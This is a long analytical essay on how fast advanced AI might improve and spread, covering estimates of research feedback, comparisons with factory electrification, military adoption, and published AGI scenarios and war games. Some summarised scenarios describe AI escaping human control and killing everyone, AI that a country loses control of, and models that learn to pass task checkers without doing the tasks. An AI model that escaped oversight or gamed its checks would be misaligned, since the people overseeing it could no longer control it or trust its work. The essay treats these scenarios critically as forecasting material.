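There is also some evidence about research judgement. Anthropic compared the next steps chosen by its models with those chosen by human researchers. Its 2025 models chose the better step half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Another group's automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced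 people can complete in hours or days. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in both judgement and execution in four attempts at autonomous research.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether all this is enough for AI progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is about 1, as they assume, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or each round of improvement will be smaller than the last. That requires research productivity to rise by about 15% per point.

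The score of Anthropic's best model rose 16 points between February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported by the end, productivity rose by about 9% per point. With METR's upper figure of a twofold gain, it rose by about 4% per point. Researchers would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over that period to meet the threshold.

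So the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself, but the margin is smaller than it looks. At an r of 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central values, the threshold would fall to about 8%, below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became steadily more useful to researchers, so the most recent points may have been worth more. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

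Chan and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the present but are more emphatic about the risk. Their September 2026 paper has more than twenty authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and they want governments to require companies to report on this automation. Agreement among people from competing companies and academia is significant, but it would be stronger evidence if they had each worked from separate data. The paper draws on the same few estimates of r and the same company reports as the rest of the literature.

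### What would make a step of decades likely?

An r below 1 seems at first to be enough. At r = 0.8, twenty doublings take 82 years. But that figure assumes that nobody adds any chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In the same equation, more chips mean more AI researchers, which can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows how long ten doublings would take with different rates of growth in compute, if progress starts at the same pace as before:

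| r | Fixed compute | Compute grows 20% a year | Compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 0.5 | over 500 years | 25 years | 6 years |

If compute triples every year, the step takes about six years even with an r of 0.5. The step would take decades only if returns were weak and compute grew slowly, or if there were an obstacle that isn't in the equation.

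A measured r well below 1 for efficiency, taken from a period when compute grew slowly, would be evidence of weak returns. An r of 0.5 isn't far-fetched, since it lies inside Tadepalli's 95% interval. Companies could help establish r by publishing how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, but they mostly don't.

Growth in compute could slow for reasons unrelated to AI research. Tripling compute every year would soon require a large share of the economy, unless AI raises output fast enough to pay for more. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments might also slow development deliberately. None of these has yet stopped the growth of compute, but weak returns would start to matter a great deal if that growth merely slowed from 230% a year to 20%.

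The most important obstacle outside the equation would be a need for full-scale experiments. If small experiments no longer predicted what worked in the largest models, AI progress would depend on how quickly companies could build data centres, regardless of the number of AI researchers. A second obstacle would be a persistent gap between narrow and broad ability. AI might become superhuman at improving code but still make slow progress in fields where each lesson takes months of practical work. We would have good evidence of this gap if work at AI companies were almost fully automated for several years and the pace of progress outside coding and mathematics changed little.

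## How long would advanced AI take to spread through economies and armed forces?

A new capability raises output only after people have rebuilt their work around it, which can take far longer than inventing it. Economists often cite factory electrification because each step is documented and most of the delay came after working electric motors existed.

### What American factories did with the electric motor

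In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the machines to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, however few machines were in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electrically driven factory machinery to about 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, which might drive more than a thousand looms and let a mill draw on distant water power, but they kept the shafts, the belts and the factory layout.

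In the mid to late 1890s manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The bigger gains came later with "unit drive", a separate motor for each machine. A factory without overhead shafts could be a light, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order that materials passed through them. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow uptake largely to the old plants, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Electricity rates also didn't fall substantially until the First World War.

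Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half (David 1990, *The Dynamo and the Computer*). By 1929 they supplied about 78%. The gains in productivity came towards the end of this period. David (1989) suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In American manufacturing, output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

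Other changes besides electricity contributed to the gains of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices within about a decade. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Electrified plants made this worthwhile, because a mistake could disrupt the whole flow of materials and experienced workers made fewer mistakes. Firms were also investing heavily in new buildings. It took the 46 years from 1883 to 1929 for the motors, cheap power, new plants and a different workforce all to be in place, so those years don't measure a natural speed for electricity's spread.

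### Adoption across countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies spread faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates that the lag fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000.

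These lags measure how long a country takes to start using a technology, and heavy use may come much later. According to the same working paper, developing economies still use new technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that late adoption explains a significant part of the income gap that opened between countries in the nineteenth century, but that differences in intensity of use explain the divergence in the twentieth. A 15-year lag for AI would therefore be a poor guide to when AI would change a country's output.

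### "Normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI and predict that it will transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect a large effect. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use those methods) and from adoption by people and firms. A later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, divides adoption into two parts. Individuals have to learn to use a product, and then organisations and laws have to change, which often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

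Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't remove the limits on later stages. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives real-world testing as one such limit. Developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent have to wait for it to fail in real conditions before they can fix it, and people may not want to be test subjects. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop this way.

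Their recent statements keep the forecast but attach a condition. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades rather than months or years. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in AI research, as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

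This is a major condition, because many forecasts of a short transition depend on the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is also hard to test. They attach no probabilities to it and decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. They may be right, but readers can't tell whether "decades" means twenty years or sixty.

### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

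A factory owner had to buy and install a motor, whereas an AI company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model on the same day through software they already use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people who have access to AI don't necessarily use it. They argue that ChatGPT's first 100 million users were curious early adopters, and a year later the number had apparently only doubled. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

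That last example also supports the opposite view. Use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically selects when to use reasoning. At least some of the delay had come from a menu that most people ignored, so a single product update could remove that part of the delay, which was not possible when factories had to be rearranged.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals, insurers and courts mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people, partly for safety reasons. One AI tool for detecting sepsis missed two thirds of cases. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the fastest, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace and that cautious institutions no longer control access. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, integrate it and train its doctors, but any doctor can open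 a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

The two figures come from about the same time, so most of the gap must come from whom the researchers asked and what they counted as use. Neither figure is a good measure of how much medicine has changed.

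A stronger argument is that sufficiently capable AI would help to deploy itself. An AI system that matched people at most cognitive work could study how a firm operates, redesign its procedures, write software to connect old systems and train the staff, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that adopted them. The argument is strongest where a shortage of knowledge or skilled labour causes the delay, as it partly did with electrification. It is weaker where old equipment is still profitable to use, a regulator has to approve changes, or someone must take legal responsibility for mistakes. The AI Futures Project thinks superintelligent AI could also persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

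New firms could avoid some of the remaining obstacles. A company that uses AI for most of its work from the start has no old procedures to replace, and it can take customers from competitors that must replace theirs. This would happen fastest in software and online services, and slowly in hospitals, power companies and government departments, where few new competitors can enter.

### What businesses did with AI in 2025 and 2026

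AI adoption seemed to have stalled in late 2025. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the answers by firms' employment and estimated that 11% of Americans used AI at work, one percentage point lower than before. A separate survey by Alex Bick and colleagues found that 12.6% of working-age adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2025, up from 12.1% a year earlier. In February 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the spread of AI "sort of surprisingly slow", according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*.

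Growth then resumed. The share of American firms that reported using AI to the Census Bureau rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. The earlier figure of 11% is weighted by firm size, so the difference between 11% and 18% doesn't measure growth.

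Large companies have moved further, with little effect on profits so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise and remained below 40%. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 89% of them saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% in total over the next three years, though 60% expected none.

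AI can speed up one task without increasing the output of finished products by as much. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads showed no corresponding increase, according to an account MIT Sloan published in September 2026. People still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. Some of the extra code may bring benefits that releases and downloads don't measure, such as better internal tools. But programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily, so the weak effect on finished software suggests that other industries could also see limited gains.

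### How long until nearly every firm uses AI?

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once few non-users remain. On this curve, the odds of adoption grow by the same percentage every year. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of adopters.

At 18% the odds are 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, and at 22% they are 0.22/0.78, or 0.282. The odds therefore grew by 28% in eight months, or about 46% a year. At 90% the odds are 9, 32 times as high as at 22%. If the odds kept growing at 46% a year, the share would pass 50% after about three and a half years and reach 90% after a little over nine.

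Small errors in these figures change the answer a lot. Adoption would reach 90% in about twelve years if the share actually rose from 18.5% to 21.5%, which would round to nearly the same figures, but in about seven years if it rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. The calculation also assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI and that improvements in the technology won't change the rate. Adoption could easily speed up, because a system as capable as a skilled employee would be worth far more to a firm than a 2026 chatbot.

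For comparison, the odds for electric power in American factories (the ratio of electric to other power) grew by about 16% a year between 1899 and 1919. At that rate, going from 22% to 90% would take more than twenty years. AI seems to be spreading two or three times as fast, but the comparison overstates its speed because the electrification figures measure the share of factory power that came from electric motors, while the AI figures count any firm that uses AI at all.

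A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs most of its operations. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users, or about 15% of all the businesses, had fully integrated it into their core operations. Only 18% of the users had adopted agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). A survey of workers at small businesses, covered in MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, shows a similar pattern, as do the figures for all American adults in Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*.

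| Source | Any use | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|
| The Tribune, August 2026 survey | 86% of small businesses in the programme | About 15% had fully integrated AI |
| MHL News, 2026 | Half of small-business workers | About 3% automated workflows with little human involvement |
| @IT, late 2025 to early 2026 | 69% of firms in four countries | Executives used AI about 1.5 hours a week |
| Narayanan, August 2024 | 40% of US adults | 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours |

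Hours are an imperfect measure too, because brief use can have large effects. The AI Futures Project notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. Still, hours are more closely tied to output than the number of users is. The expert panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, which would still leave most hours unassisted.

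How intensively firms use AI may not follow the same curve as the number of firms using it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, finds that the spread of technologies no longer follows a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. Nine years is therefore an estimate of when nearly all firms would use some AI. The economic effects could come much later, or sooner if a few large firms did most of an industry's work with AI while smaller ones barely used it.

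### Robots, power and factories

Much of the economy is physical work. Software can be used to plan a wall, but people or machines have to build it, and the machines need factories, minerals and electricity. Even the AI Futures Project acknowledges more barriers in industry, especially where firms have to build robots and refit factories, though it doesn't think these barriers will last long.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how quickly AI could expand physical production. They think AI would at first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with existing physical technology and AI doing all the cognitive work, robots and the factories that make them could produce a complete copy of themselves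 in about a year. They also suggest that much later, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks, but stress how uncertain this is.

A one-year doubling would be far outside past experience. In Devine's figures, the capital used in American manufacturing grew about thirteenfold between 1879 and 1929, doubling every 13 years on average. In the fastest decade it doubled in about eight years. Labour was one limit on this growth, because each new factory needed workers and a population can't double in a year. Robots that build robots would remove that limit.

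The pace then depends partly on how much of the output goes into further expansion. Suppose robots could do 1% of the world's physical work, and that the robots and factories could together make a copy of themselves in a year. If they did nothing else, they would double every year and could do all the work after about seven years. If only a quarter of their capacity went into making more robots and factories, and the rest made things for people to use, the stock would grow 25% a year and reach the same point after about 21 years. A government preparing for war might accept putting all the capacity into expansion, but consumers probably would not.

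Mines, power stations and power lines could slow both versions, because they take years to plan and build, and many need permission from people who live nearby. The robots also have to exist first and be reliable enough to repair one another. AI might shorten the design work a great deal, but a power company with unlimited engineering advice would still have to wait for transformers. A seven-year expansion is possible only if nearly every part of the supply chain speeds up together, because the slowest part limits the rest.

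### Armed forces

Adoption-capacity theory, which the political scientist Michael Horowitz set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains how military innovations spread mainly by how much money they require and how much an armed force has to change its organisation to use them. Rich countries can copy an expensive weapon quickly if it fits their existing way of fighting. An innovation that requires new training, careers and doctrine spreads more slowly, even among countries that can afford it. Aircraft carriers required both money and organisational change. Britain had one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but it was the American and Japanese navies that had learned to fight with fleets of carriers by the early 1940s.

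AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. Training a leading model is expensive, but running a copy costs much less, so money would limit developers more than users. The organisational demands vary with the task. A staff officer can use AI to summarise reports without changing anyone else's job. Letting AI choose targets or command vehicles affects training, communications, the chain of command and who is responsible for mistakes. Senior officers may also resist a change that makes their own experience less valuable.

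Electricity is a closer parallel to AI than the carrier is, because armed forces found so many uses for it. Drawing on the case of electricity, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly and after a long delay, and that much of the effect comes through a more productive civilian economy. Navies had electric lights and searchlights in the 1880s, radio around 1900 and radar only in the late 1930s. Each use depended on further inventions and on industries that could supply the equipment. On this view, an armed force can't get the full benefit of AI much before the economy behind it does, which would also make civilian adoption a source of national advantage.

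Early spending on AI is small by military standards. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, according to the AI Futures Project. That is roughly a thousandth of a year's defence budget. The contracts show that the department wants to use AI, but not that it has reorganised around it.

War can shorten the delay. Within about three years of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both armies in Ukraine had made small, cheap drones central to how they fought. They were losing soldiers every day and could see at once what worked. Armed forces at peace have less urgency and less evidence, so changing a whole army or navy could still plausibly take decades. Cyber operations are the main exception, because a small unit can use a new model as soon as it has access, without new ships or aircraft. A country could therefore gain a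 serious ability to disrupt its rivals' networks years before AI changed the rest of its forces.

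## What do scenarios and war games of the transition show?

Models of AI research and adoption each follow one process. A scenario combines several processes with assumptions about how governments, companies and voters would react, then works through the events in order. In a war game, people play the rivals and make some of the decisions. Both methods can directly address the balance of power, but neither can be used to estimate how likely an outcome is.

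### How authors build a scenario

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published five scenarios for advanced AI. To build them, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, consulted experts, identified the main uncertainties and used morphological analysis. This method lists the possible values of each uncertain factor, such as fast or slow progress, and looks for combinations that make sense together. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many organisations develop the best systems. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* recommends using the set to test policies, which can show whether a policy helps in only one scenario and so depends on that scenario happening.

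Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drafted RAND's eight scenarios, published in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, from the existing literature. They then tested the scenarios in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They assumed that AGI, defined strictly as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is possible and will transform the world. They chose the scenarios for their impact and say that these are not the most probable futures.

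The eight scenarios combine two forms of AGI development, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: development empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both or halts. Each outcome appears once under each form, so two scenarios would end in a halt even if the authors thought a halt had a 1% chance. The number of scenarios with a given outcome therefore doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is.

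Detailed scenarios are also less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance. Adding an eleventh step lowers that chance again, although it may make the scenario more convincing by explaining how one event led to the next.

Some authors do intend their scenario as a forecast. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), written over three Sundays, describes the author's "mainline" view of the future, though some of that view had changed by publication. For example, China masters advanced chip-making machines in the story at a date that was originally the author's median estimate. After talking to experts, the author gave only about a 30% chance of this happening so early. Even a central forecast is one path among many, and most of its details will probably be wrong.

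### Three routes to a transition of decades

A transition could last decades because AI capability stalls near human level, adoption is slow, or governments hold progress back. Each cause would affect the balance of power differently, even if the transition took equally long.

If capability stalls, the leading country makes few advances for a while, and its rivals can catch up by buying chips, hiring researchers and copying methods that already work. The balance should become more even with time. The danger is that nobody knows how long the stall will last, and one good idea could end it.

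If adoption is slow, laboratories can keep improving AI while most firms and armed forces change little. Economic and military strength would then shift slowly, and each government would have time to respond to the changes it could see. But the gap between the best laboratories could meanwhile grow very wide, and rivals might not notice.

If governments restrain AI development, anyone willing to break the rules can still make the next advance, so stability depends on whether each power can tell that the others are complying. Cheating may become easier the longer restraint lasts, because chips improve and ideas spread even if nobody trains a larger model.

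An observer could partly tell these cases apart as they happened. In a stall, new systems would improve little despite more chips and research. Under slow adoption, systems would keep improving, but people would use them for few of their working hours. Under restraint, companies would do less than they could afford to. Events could easily combine all three, and a government might mistake a rival's technical trouble for restraint, or the reverse.

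### Comparing the published scenarios

The winning entries in the Future of Life Institute's contest had to keep the United States, China and the EU in balance for at least five years after AGI. *Core Central*, by a team of seven academics, won a second prize. Two of them discuss on the institute's *Imagine A World* podcast how their world adopts a single AGI system for everyone and eventually moves beyond nation states. *Hall of Mirrors*, a third-prize winner, also has only one AGI, which its developer keeps in quarantine.

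Jackson Wagner, another finalist, instead imagined governments that make wiser decisions by using prediction markets, new forms of voting and AI research tools. In his scenario, these reforms spread because countries compete for faster growth, and the improved governments then agree on a plan for building superintelligence safely. Wagner also describes an entry by a Kenyan team in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions.

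These four worlds keep the balance by sharing the AGI, locking it away, reforming the governments or dissolving the states. None keeps it by letting several great powers each build AGI and use it against the others as they wish. Other solutions may exist, since there were about 150 entries and the rules demanded a hopeful result. Still, the four entrants were trying to make the balance last, and each found it necessary to change something fundamental about the rivalry.

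RAND's scenarios put less emphasis on balance. In its newsletter, RAND describes "Cold War 2" as a future in which decentralised development empowers America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development empowers the United States and everyone else trails. In "The Corked Bottle", the world shows restraint and halts AGI development, but only after a large-scale AI malfunction.

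The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. China steals a leading American model and stays close behind. In one ending, both countries keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, the United States slows down long enough to build AI that it can control, and an American-led order replaces the balance of power.

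*A 2032 Takeoff Story* gives the rivals several more years before takeoff. By the end of 2028, the four leading American AI companies earn about 1% of world output from AI. The United States has about five times China's capital and computing power, while China has about five times the energy, talent and robots of the United States. In 2032, AI surpasses the best human programmers, and the story then branches.

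In the fast branch, AI invents much more efficient algorithms and reaches superintelligence within months. The United States wins but loses control of its AI. In the slow branch, AI has to learn from experience as people use it, and reaching superintelligence takes about 18 months. China edges ahead because it has more researchers and because its robots let it build more computing power. American sabotage leads to a year or so of attacks by both sides, then to a war fought largely with drones and robots, which China wins. The author stresses that China keeps control of its AI because the takeoff is slower, not because China would be better at preventing an AI takeover.

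| Scenario | Length | Poles | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Central | At least five years after AGI | Three at first, then a world beyond nation states | One AGI for the whole world |
| Hall of Mirrors | At least five years after AGI | States survive, but American companies hold much of the power | AGI in quarantine; unstable |
| Wagner's world | At least five years after AGI | Many states | International plan for superintelligence |
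| The Plateau | Still no AGI in 2029 | US and China, with Europe close behind | Widely useful AI, or a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | AI agents still need human oversight in 2029 | US ahead, China and Europe behind | A few American firms dominate |
| Cold War 2 | Not one of RAND's two axes | US and its rivals, especially China | Rivals gain power |
| The New '90s | Not one of RAND's two axes | US, with others trailing | US gains power |
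| The Corked Bottle | Development halts | Several developers | Halt after a malfunction |
| AI 2027 | About a year | US and China | Human extinction, or an American-led order |
| 2032, fast branch | A few months | US ahead of China | US wins, then loses control of AI |
| 2032, slow branch | About 18 months | US and China | China wins a war |

The two branches of the 2032 story suggest that faster change isn't always more dangerous for peace. In the fast branch, the contest ends before the loser can do much about it. In the slow branch, the United States has time to see that it is losing and to attack, but not to rebuild its industry. If that reasoning is right, the risk of war could be greatest at some intermediate speed. One author's story can't establish this, but it gives a reason to ask whether a somewhat slower takeoff would be safer or would only give frightened governments time to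 act.

The table also lacks any scenario in which several powers each have AGI and live with it for decades. *The Plateau* and *Hall of Mirrors* come closest to a long transition.

### A stall: The Plateau

In this scenario by Özcan and colleagues, AI companies run short of high-quality text in 2025 and 2026. They turn to training by trial and error, with software that checks whether the model has completed a task. This works for narrow tasks, but models often learn to pass the check without completing the task, and each new field needs its own checker. Investors lose interest, and a renewed trade war between the United States and China raises the cost of American data centres.

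Europe takes the opportunity to catch up. Its governments increase investment, partly with private money from the Middle East, and the best AI company in one member state almost matches the leading American and Chinese companies. By late 2026, talk of an AI arms race has largely faded. Officials in Washington and Beijing still distrust each other, but they no longer believe that AI will give either side a decisive military advantage.

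Early in 2027 the leading company, called FrontierAI, makes one last attempt by training a model with five times as much computing power as any previous public model. The scenario's two endings depend on whether this works.

In "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using existing tools. Doctors learn to check AI's recommendations, small models run on ordinary phones, and companies strengthen their defences against cybercrime. By 2029 AI is a cheap and common tool, and no country has gained much over the others.

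In "Decentralised Mayhem", the gamble succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later a second company has a comparable model, which it releases for anyone to download. It adds safeguards against misuse, but a research group removes them in December 2027. Criminals use the altered versions to attack shops, logistics networks and town governments. The major powers often tolerate attacks on their rivals. After attackers compromise thousands of American servers, the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the largest models, and the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers.

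In the second ending, the states stay in balance because the breakthrough spreads too quickly for any of them to use it to dominate the others, but its spread leaves all of them less secure. Both endings start with officials who have stopped worrying about an AI race because they believe AI has certain limits. In the second ending, a single training run proves that belief wrong.

Events have already departed from this timeline. AI companies were still adding chips rapidly in 2026, and AI was doing a growing share of their laboratories' work. A stall could still come later, but it would start with more capable AI already in use. Europe's chance of catching up would then depend on how far ahead the leaders were when they stalled.

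### A quarantined AGI: Hall of Mirrors

Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, created the scenario *Hall of Mirrors* with two collaborators and explained it in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* interview. In the scenario, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, owns the only AGI, Siren. DeepMind screens everyone who works with Siren, monitors even people who have only listened to its music, and lets it write a few books on approved subjects. Vassar thinks giving Siren more than a tiny influence would end the world almost at once.

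Less general systems, similar to improved chatbots, meanwhile spread everywhere. They could in theory replace every white-collar worker, but organisations keep their staff for political and personal reasons, and many jobs are almost entirely office politics. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap and most people live fairly well. People also live in separate media worlds. The largest is Chinese, where a state with very capable surveillance promotes a new form of Confucianism.

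This transition is long because a company holds back the one dangerous system and organisations choose not to use the safer ones fully. High computing costs and political disputes over funding slow research further.

In the scenario, the balance survives because nobody else builds an AGI. Vassar's explanation is that most people can't tell Siren from ordinary AI, so almost no money goes to rivals. That is believable of the public but much less so of the Chinese government or any large intelligence agency, which would have experts to explain the difference and a strong motive to listen to them. The scenario depends on such governments remaining uninterested for years.

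It's also unclear how many powers would be left to balance each other. In Vassar's scenario, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are the only organisations in the United States still capable of large-scale coordinated action, and elected politicians mostly work by influencing their supporters. A US government that can't carry out a policy would do little to balance China, even if the country's borders and constitution were unchanged.

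Vassar calls the world in his story "very, very unstable" because it contains even one AGI, and says people will eventually need something more permanent than quarantine. He also thinks it "extremely contrived" that humanity would handle AGI carefully enough to survive if it arrived as quickly as it does in the story. He expects AGI to develop much more slowly and sees that as a reason for hope, but slower development doesn't show how to keep a balance once AGI exists.

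### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition over AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Four teams play governments and technology companies and decide how to spend limited resources. What they can build next depends on a technology tree, which sets out the advances that each discovery makes possible.

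The facilitators' main lessons were that races to develop AI destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial in reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most outcomes in words and give few counts, so readers can't reliably estimate from their paper how often competition led to war or lasting cooperation.

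Journalists watched one game in Paris, whose 12 players included former officials, academics and AI researchers. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China in the game's first hour. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety that turn. One team then released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and eventually killed everyone.

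The players chose to block the chips, neglect safety and release the model. The rules and the moderator determined the other outcomes, including the effect of the blockade on Taiwan and what happened after the release. According to TIME, the organisers expect powerful AI within a few years, think it very likely to be dangerous, and built this view into the game. The Paris result is therefore some evidence of how such players compete, but not evidence that an untested model would cause extinction.

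The lack of spending on safety in that turn is more informative, because the players could have chosen otherwise. But players know that nobody will die if they take a risk, and they may want to see what the next technology does. A real company has customers, employees and regulators to consider, though its investors may push it to take risks.

Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, said he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how fast things can go wrong. That aim is reasonable for a teaching exercise, but it makes the game less useful for measuring how often things go wrong, because a game in which everyone cooperates would teach that lesson badly.

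### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In RAND's games, participants decide what the US government should do in a single crisis. In *Two Moonshots*, the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, they act as the president's senior advisers, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. American intelligence first reports that China will spend $200 billion to try to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

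RAND ran this scenario six times. Participants had trouble deciding whether either claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Many favoured investment in AI and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving American companies access to sensitive or classified data. Participants most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those most worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with Beijing.

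The report doesn't give the number of people who took each position. The exercise also couldn't produce wars or successful agreements, because nobody played China. The Chinese programme was scripted, and the exercise ended with advice to the president, before any rival could respond. The results help show how American advisers might divide and what the division depends on, but they can't establish whether either policy would have worked.

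*Two Moonshots* belongs to a larger series. RAND's Rich Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players per run. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on a scenario that was run four times. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on an exercise about biological threats. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the total number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

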